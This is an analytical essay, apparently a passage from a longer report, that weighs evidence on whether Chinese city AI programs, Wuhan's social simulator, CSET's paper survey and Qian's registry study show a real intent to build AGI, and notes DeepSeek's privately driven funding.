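
If AgentSociety does show where Wuhan is heading, Wuhan's route to AGI relies on language models. Zhu might not object, since in March 2025 he called his relationship with large models one of "symbiosis". He compared them to the human subconscious, which supports perception and memory while another system makes the decisions.

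### What could "millions of people" mean?

In March 2025 Chen Shuo, who heads BIGAI's multi-agent laboratory, said that the simulator creates a virtual society "containing millions of people". This could mean that the simulator has a data record for every resident, that a million simple figures move around a map, or that a million agents each plan their next actions. The last would be a far greater achievement and need far more computing power.

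In AgentSociety, Piao and colleagues tested their city model with 1 million simulated people who only moved around, and each step took about 0.17 seconds. When the team added language models, it ran about 10,000 agents, and one round of activity took some 54,000 model calls and nearly eight minutes, even in the fastest setup. At the same rate, one round for a million agents would take almost 13 hours and 2.7 billion tokens.

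The paper also reports 5 million interactions. An agent had about 492 interactions a day, so 10,000 agents would reach that total in roughly one simulated day. About 466 of the 492 were requests for information from the city model, and only nine were messages to other agents.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes OASIS, a social media simulator that supports up to a million agents. Many of its agents are inactive at any given time, and some actions do not involve a language model, which reduces the computation needed. The Wuhan simulator could take similar shortcuts. Since the Wuhan institute puts the population in its data at 1.18 million, Chen's "millions" is most likely the number of people the simulator represents, and is little evidence of how many of them can reason.

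### Does Wuhan's AI learn from the city?

For CSET's loop to work, city services would have to record what happened after the AI gave advice, and developers would have to use those records to improve the AI. The improvements would also have to carry over to other kinds of tasks to be a step toward AGI rather than just better city software.

Hannas and colleagues show that companies use Wuhan's computers and that researchers have built a simulator. For the rest of the loop, they rely largely on announcements, institute websites and local press reports, written by people with good reason to make the projects sound important. They do not identify a decision that officials changed because of the simulator, or a test on which a Wuhan system improved through use in the city.

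One piece of their evidence for state support is particularly weak. They cite a January 2025 guide from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's main funder of basic research, as confirmation that the state backs the social simulator. In the passage they quote, the foundation asks for physically realistic simulations in which agents can act. The passage does not mention Wuhan, cities or social governance.

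The data the Wuhan institute describes would make the simulated residents more like real ones, but that is different from teaching an AI through contact with the city. Zhu also wants agents to develop by living in the simulated society. That could work, but it would mean training in a simulator, as with TongTong, without needing real residents to take part.

A project in Shandong province looks more like CSET's loop. Another Peking University institute and the Party committee for legal affairs in Cao County, which has 1.7 million people, built a system to help local officials handle disputes. Huanqiu's *北京大学城市治理研究院发布城市治理大模型UGGPT* (2026) reports that the system looks up laws, suggests what to do and adjusts based on how cases turn out. If this description is accurate, the system does learn from the work of government, but it is a large model with a narrow job, and getting better at settling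 disputes would not make it AGI.

### Would the system spread across China?

CSET's best argument for a national program is that China often tries things locally first. China's network of service centers for new technology companies began in Wuhan in 1987, and the city's East Lake zone later became the country's second national "innovation demonstration zone", after Zhongguancun in Beijing. If the simulator proved useful, other cities would probably want one. But a business center or a special zone is easier to copy than a technology still under development, and a pilot can end without spreading.

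There is less evidence of an actual plan to extend the Wuhan system. Hannas and colleagues quote Wuhan AI Research's promise of being "based in Wuhan, radiating to Hubei, and serving the whole country". Many kinds of Chinese organizations use this formula, including ones with no interest in AI. A CSET presentation that The Washington Times reported on in July 2025 described the system's intended expansion in the same sequence, from Wuhan to Hubei to all of China.

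The analysts also point to a brochure from the PKU-Wuhan institute with a diagram whose stages run from communities to cities to "country and civilization". Elsewhere, the institute uses almost the same stages to describe what the simulator will represent as it grows. The last stage may therefore mean a simulation of a whole country rather than a system that officials install throughout China.

### Is it a surveillance system?

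Hannas and colleagues see a connection between the simulator and "city brains", like the one in Beijing's 2023 measures, and China's "safe city" surveillance programs. They also report Zhu's denial that it is a city brain or a digital twin (a virtual copy of a city). He wrote that it is "a general-purpose intelligent agent on a social scale".

Zhu's answer describes the kind of program he wants to build, but it does not rule out using surveillance data or giving the results to the police. He has also promoted the simulator as a way to monitor population flows. De-identified data offer residents some protection, but detailed records of where people go can sometimes reveal who they are.

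CSET is also suspicious of Tsinghua's experiment on angry messages. The experiment found that suspending accounts works better than cutting links, which would be useful to a censor but also to any company that moderates a social network. The surveillance concern does not depend on the AGI claim, because officials could use a fairly crude simulator to rehearse their response to a protest.

### Wuhan since the CSET report

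At a trade fair in July 2025, the Wuhan institute showed a virtual-reality tour of Chinese history in which visitors could plant rice or join scholars on their way to the imperial exams, according to Science and Technology Daily's *A VR Journey Across Ten Millennia of Chinese Civilization* (2025). Two months later, the institute said that its social simulator was still at the community and city level and covered only one urban area. It planned to open the simulator to researchers from other countries, which would let outsiders check what the agents can do.

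Wuhan AI Research and Wuhan University opened a joint studio on 3 November 2025 to build a watershed simulator, according to the university's *WHU and Wuhan AI Research launch AI-enhanced watershed simulator studio* (2025). The simulator will model weather, water supplies and aquatic life together to help officials manage rivers and adapt to climate change. The project fits the city's interest in testing decisions on a computer first, but it has no obvious connection to AGI.

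Tsinghua's researchers have also continued their work, revising the AgentSociety paper in April 2026. The journal iFuture accepted it in July. A related article, *大型社会模拟器：开发、验证与应用* (2026), describes social simulators that run on language models as moving from research tools to practical infrastructure, for uses such as testing policies and simulating how public opinion might develop.

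## Do these programs show that Chinese cities intend to build AGI?

For most cities, these programs do not show an intention to build AGI. Beijing pays for research that could lead to AGI, and Anhui's government has said it wants new routes to general AI. But officials elsewhere could have written nearly all of their plans without considering AGI. Analysts of China disagree about this, partly because some study research papers and others study products, budgets and speeches.

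### Who thinks what

Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation makes the boldest case that the pursuit of AGI is real, calling it a top-priority project for the Communist Party. In his view, Party leaders see advanced research and wide use of AI as parts of one strategy. They expect wide use to bring growth and public support, and breakthroughs to give the state a powerful technology of its own. Local governments test the strategy through competitions, subsidies and research platforms.

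Two of his examples are general AI competitions held in December 2023. More than 120 companies took part in the one in Inner Mongolia, and more than 300 teams entered the other, in Anhui, which offered some winners large subsidies to set up in the province. Both contests were about applications, and a province that only wanted to attract companies would have run them the same way.

Johnson also treats documents that do not mention AGI as evidence of an AGI strategy. He thinks Xi's 2018 speech on AI presupposed AGI ambitions, and he describes the AI agents in the State Council's 2025 "AI+" guidance as "applied AGI". If research and ordinary products both count as evidence of an AGI strategy, it is hard to imagine an AI policy that would count against one.

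CSET's analysts also think the pursuit is real, but stress that it follows several routes. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) argues that China can enrich itself by putting AI into machines while also approaching AGI. The Berlin research institute MERICS is more cautious. It lists economic growth, military power and "possibly" AGI among the benefits that Chinese leaders see in embodied AI.

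Other analysts see the programs as industrial policy with a fashionable label. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". He said they want efficient models, wide adoption and AI in physical products, partly because Chinese developers lack chips and capital. *Full Stack*, a study for the RAND Corporation by Chan, Smith and colleagues, reaches the same conclusion, as does The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025). VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, adds that officials want AI use that they can monitor and steer.

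ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from early 2025 between a believer and a skeptic, gives the best evidence for this view. A couple of months after the Politburo first promoted general AI, an opinion piece in the Party's newspaper, People's Daily, defined it as AI that can do several kinds of task. The industry ministry then made general AI a funding topic, alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots. The projects it described would have computing centers with 1,024 chips, far too few to compete with the leading American laboratories. ChinaTalk judged the skeptic's case stronger, at least about the government.

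A third possibility is that cities mainly want industry but also fund a few small, long-range bets on AGI. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a similar "messy" mixture of motives for China as a whole. In its account, AGI is moving up the government's list of priorities but does not guide Chinese AI as it guides Silicon Valley. This third explanation fits the evidence best for Beijing, but the desire for industry explains Shenzhen's plans almost entirely.

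### What can 850 papers prove?

*China's Cognitive AI Research*, a 2023 CSET study, provides the most systematic evidence that China is pursuing AGI. Hannas and three coauthors examined whether published research supported claims by scientists in China that the country was working toward AGI. They searched academic databases, journal collections and the internet for Chinese- and English-language papers from 2018 to 2022 by authors with Chinese affiliations.

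The team listed 12 subjects that an AGI might depend on, because a search for the term "general AI" would have missed most of the relevant work. These included reasoning and common sense, memory, planning, learning from few examples, self-awareness, artificial emotion, embodiment and brain-like chips. Large language models were also on the list but were not a particular focus.

The first search found about 500 papers. The team removed some off-topic papers and scored the rest to find good leads. A paper got two points if the team's expert considered it significant, and one point each for a highly ranked journal, major state funding, many citations and many downloads. About a third scored three or more, and the team looked for other work by their authors. Further searches by scientist, institute, funding code and conference brought the collection to 850 papers.

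The papers covered all 12 subjects, and 105 fell under more than one. Another 61 discussed AGI itself without tackling a specific problem. The team recorded 1,760 Chinese authors, 245 of whom had worked on at least two of the papers. The authors came from 370 Chinese institutions, and Beijing stood out. The table shows the five Beijing institutions that CSET highlighted.

| Institution | Papers |
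|---|---|
| Peking University | 153 |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | 152 |
| Tsinghua University | 139 |
| University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | 104 |
| BIGAI | 39 |

CSET says these five institutions account for 587 papers, or 70 percent of the collection. But 587 is the sum of the five counts, so a paper with authors at two of the institutions probably counts twice. That must happen often, because several BIGAI scientists also work at Peking University, and the Academy's university trains students in the Academy's own institutes. The true share is almost certainly lower. Beijing also has many of China's best computer scientists, and the study does not compare these papers with other Chinese AI research, so it can't show whether AGI-related work is any more concentrated there than other work.

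The collection shows that many capable Chinese scientists were studying abilities that an AGI would need, but it is much weaker evidence of why they did so. Someone who teaches a program to learn from a few examples may want to build AGI, or may want to detect a rare disease. American and European universities also publish a lot on these subjects, and CSET did not run the same search on their work.

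The number 850 is also hard to interpret because the team deliberately left out thousands of papers on routine uses such as self-driving cars and surveillance. The collection is therefore weak evidence of how much of China's AI research concerns general abilities. The team acknowledges that other researchers could not fully repeat the selection because it relied on expert judgment. The count could also be too low, since China may keep some strategic research secret and the team had no access to the full text of dissertations.

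CSET's *Summary of “China’s Cognitive AI Research”* goes further and says the papers confirm that China is moving toward broadly capable AI "as a matter of state policy". Research papers alone cannot establish state policy. The study links them to policy through the State Council's 2017 plan, which it says treats general AI as a key to world leadership, although the term appears only once in the plan. The papers end in 2022, so they cannot show the effect of the cities' 2023 programs. They do show that Beijing's scientists were interested in the subject before the city wrote its measures.

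### What can 6,000 registrations prove?

*China's AI Landscape*, by Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, examines the generative AI services that developers have put on the market. Since 2023, developers have had to file such services with regulators before launching them to the public. Qian analyzed more than 6,000 of these records, up to November 2025. One set covers AI models, and the other covers the algorithms that generate text, images, sound or video.

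Private companies led the development and use of models throughout the period, and the article's title calls the result "a free-for-all, not a central plan". State bodies mostly built specialized models, such as one for civil engineering, or used existing models for narrow jobs. Public hospitals had launched five medical assistants, and state-controlled banks had launched seven customer service assistants. Most leading companies were also developing products for particular markets. Qian names DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose founders talk about AGI, as exceptions.

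Qian also found that Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang accounted for more than 80 percent of the activity. All five have money and skilled workers, and governments there pay for registrations. Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) between 2023 and 2025. Dozens of cities in these areas offer between 500,000 and 5 million yuan for each filing, then cite the number of local models as a sign that the city is competitive. Qian suspects that some of those models are based in a city only on paper, because it paid the most.

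The number of registrations would be a poor measure of progress even without the subsidies. An earlier count in Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* found 3,739 registered tools by April 2025, of which Alibaba had 66, more than any other company. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which changed the industry, appear in the model records as a single entry because developers rarely register new versions.

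A more serious limitation of the registry as evidence about AGI is that it leaves out military projects, companies' internal systems and unreleased research. A laboratory could work on AGI for ten years without appearing in it. Private leadership does not rule out a central plan either, because a government can steer companies with money and rules. Qian thinks the state may have coordinated a group of developers that entered the market in mid-2023. The evidence for competition between cities is therefore stronger than the evidence that the central government has no plan.

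CSET's team removed ordinary applications to find research on general abilities, while Qian used a registry that consists mainly of applications and omits most research. Their different conclusions are therefore unsurprising. Both could be largely right, because thousands of Chinese scientists can work on parts of general intelligence while most Chinese companies sell customer-service software.

### Why would officials write the same plan anyway?

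Local leaders depend on their superiors for promotion, so they benefit from visibly responding to the central government's signals. The city of Beijing's quick response to the Politburo in 2023 fits this pattern. Local governments also issued their own AI development policies after the State Council's 2017 plan (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In 2025, the premier included embodied AI in the annual government work report for the first time, and about ten provinces and cities included it in theirs, according to Hannas and colleagues.

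Local leaders also compete with each other and have to show economic growth. A company that moves to Hefei instead of Hangzhou brings Hefei jobs, tax revenue and another AI model that the mayor can claim for the city. A research program that might produce AGI in 15 years does little for an official who expects to change jobs in five years. Tao and colleagues describe the same problem with computing centers in western China, where local governments invest for political gain and some of the machines go unused.

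These incentives can make a plan's wording almost worthless as evidence of belief. Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaders in 20 percent of cities really want AGI. After the Politburo's signal, 95 percent of them publish a plan for general AI, but so do 80 percent of the leaders who only want growth and promotion. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a city with such a plan wants AGI:

(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.23

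The plan raises the chance that the city wants AGI from 20 percent to only 23 percent. Paying for years of research on general agents with no product in sight would be better evidence, because an official with no interest in AGI has less reason to do it. If half of the cities that want AGI would fund such research, but only a tenth of the others would, the funding would raise the chance from 20 percent to 56 percent.

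Timing can also help show whether officials believed in AGI or were only following the central government. Beijing was funding BIGAI and an AGI innovation park well before the Politburo mentioned general AI, and Anhui kept the term after the national slogan had changed to "AI+". Officials in both places were therefore doing more than repeating the current slogan, although Anhui may have kept the term only because companies recognized it. Guangdong adopted the term after the Politburo did and soon dropped it from its titles, as would be expected if its officials were only following the central government.

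Anhui's plan had the most ambitious language of any, yet the province is not among the five areas that dominate Qian's registry. A province trying to catch up may promise more than one that already has the companies.

### Four tests for the cities

A city that intended to build AGI would probably name a goal beyond present systems, measure progress by what machines can do, pay for frontier research, and keep the goal in its next plan. The table shows how the five governments compare on these tests.

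| Place | Goal beyond present systems? | Targets for ability? | Money for frontier research? | Has the goal lasted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | Yes: new theory and other routes to general AI | Only an undefined "early form" | Yes, but the share is unknown | Research continues; the goal has left the main aims |
| Shanghai | Partly: basic theory of general AI | No | Some | In calls for research projects, but not in the main plan |
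| Shenzhen | No | No | Some, with no clear link to general AI | It never set one |
| Guangdong | Not clearly | No | Not clear | No |
| Anhui | Yes: several other routes | For its large model only | Not clear | Yes, mostly as the name of an industry |

The evidence of intent is strongest for Beijing, mainly because of its spending on research institutes. Anhui's written goals are just as ambitious, but there is less evidence that the province funded them. Shenzhen has serious AI research but no visible plan for AGI.

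The evidence on Shanghai is more mixed than its main plans suggest. In April 2025, months after the city's main program dropped the term "general AI", its economy commission invited proposals under the heading of "new-generation" general AI. The Jamestown Foundation lists the subjects as embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence. The first task, according to Hannas and colleagues, was to build computing facilities, datasets and model libraries for training robots. Shanghai therefore still used the term when funding research, although this task would be just as useful to a robot company.

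The most consistent finding is that the programs don't set targets for what AI should be able to do, though officials could have set some. In October 2024, the national standards library issued a guide that grades embodied AI in stages, with AGI as the last. Four months later, Beijing's plan for embodied AI instead set targets for the number of robots and companies, and for an industrial cluster worth 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion).

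Officials may still be interested in AGI. A city that can arrange for factories to make 10,000 robots can't ensure that scientists will give AI common sense by 2027. An official who expects superiors to check the results would avoid setting such a target even if he believed AGI was close.

Johnson could also object that a plan for adoption can serve AGI. Leading American companies also count customers and revenue, and use both to pay for their research. A similar argument applies to robots. In ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian describes a Chinese view that AGI depends on machines learning from the physical world. If that view is right, warehouse robots could help produce AGI even if the mayor wanted only cheaper deliveries. But we can learn very little about officials' intentions from a result they might reach by accident.

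### The institutes want AGI

The institutes' intentions are much easier to judge. BIGAI passes all four tests. The evidence for TongTong is weak, but that bears on whether BIGAI has succeeded, not on what it intends. Leaders at BAAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory also argue openly for routes to AGI.

Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen shows why a director's aims should be considered separately from a city's. Its head, Gao Wen, once briefed Xi on AI and was among the most frequent authors in CSET's collection of papers. In February 2025 he wrote in People's Daily that the world was moving from weak to strong AI, according to ChinaTalk. Under Shenzhen's own plan, however, his laboratory mostly supplies computing power and data.

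Beijing officials funded BIGAI knowing that Zhu wanted to build AGI, since he put that goal in the institute's name. This is good evidence that some of them considered AGI worth a bet, but weaker evidence that the city government as a whole expects the bet to succeed. Governments also fund fusion research without relying on it for their near-term electricity supply. And an institute brings in famous scientists, trains students and produces spin-off companies, which city officials would value even if they thought AGI was impossible.

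Cities and their scientific advisers may influence each other. Beijing's measure 11 uses BIGAI's own term, "general agents". Advisers can get their vocabulary into a city's plans and then cite those plans as proof that the city shares their aims.

### DeepSeek did it without a city program

DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, is the best-known Chinese company that states AGI as its aim. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said "Our destination is AGI", according to ChinaTalk. The company grew out of Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, which paid for its research. DeepSeek had no outside investors, public or private, when it released R1 in January 2025.

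Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, report that DeepSeek raised $7 billion in 2026 in its first outside round, from investors including Tencent, the battery maker CATL and the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund. In May, Fortune (2026) had named a different state investor, the fund that backs China's chipmakers, as the round's leader. Both funds belong to the central government, and neither report mentions a city fund.

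Liang supplied 40 percent of the 50 billion yuan himself, according to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*. That is about 20 billion yuan, roughly what Beijing's largest AI fund would invest in three years at an even pace. He has told investors that research comes before quick profits. In July he paused a second round, partly because he was annoyed that his remarks to investors had appeared online.

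DeepSeek may well have benefited from Hangzhou in ordinary ways, such as from its universities and many software engineers. It may also have received subsidies. Qian reports that the city offers 50 million yuan for large foundation models, but that is only a thousandth of what DeepSeek raised in 2026. Liang is very unlikely to have adopted his goal because of a local plan, or to give it up if the plan disappeared.

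Zhipu has relied more on public support, through BAAI and several cities' investors. Alibaba, another Hangzhou company, calls AGI its ultimate goal and planned to spend more than 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) on computing over three years, according to ChinaTalk. Companies have an incentive to talk about AGI because it helps them recruit scientists and impress investors. Even so, most of the money for China's serious attempts to build AGI with large models now appears to come from companies and their investors.

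City programs matter more for research that investors avoid. BIGAI might not exist without Beijing's support, because few private investors would pay for ten years of work on an agent with values. If every city ended its general AI program, China would probably still have several companies trying to build AGI, but far fewer people looking for a way to build it without relying on large language models.

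### How far can city plans show what China wants?

A city's plan is weak evidence of the central government's aims. Cities interpret short national statements in ways that suit them, and China's leaders let many local experiments end without copying them. The central government's own spending and the actions of its ministries are better evidence, and in early 2025 they looked modest. ChinaTalk found no "whole nation" effort to concentrate resources on AGI, and a vice premier had said that China would not join in unrestrained international competition.

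Some specialists are now less sure that China's leaders and companies are uninterested in AGI. Thompson (2026) interviewed a dozen specialists for *How China Thinks About AI*. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said that AI is by far the technology China's leaders care about most, but that they value it for its uses across many industries and do not judge each advance by how close it brings AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute thinks Chinese companies are more serious about AGI than most people believe, and calls himself an outlier for saying so.

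ChinaTalk named two signs that would suggest a national push: leaders changing how they talk about AGI, and the government or major investors concentrating their resources. Both have since partly appeared. In the new five-year plan, the government promises to explore paths to general AI. A central fund has invested in a company that openly wants to build it, and the city of Beijing plans a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese chips, about a hundred times the size of the industry ministry's earlier projects. But the cluster could serve many purposes, and the city announced it as part of a plan to expand the AI industry.

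National and local wording have also diverged. The city of Beijing's 2026 plans seemed to show fading interest in general AI just as the term entered the national five-year plan. The city's plans were therefore a poor guide to the central government's interest.
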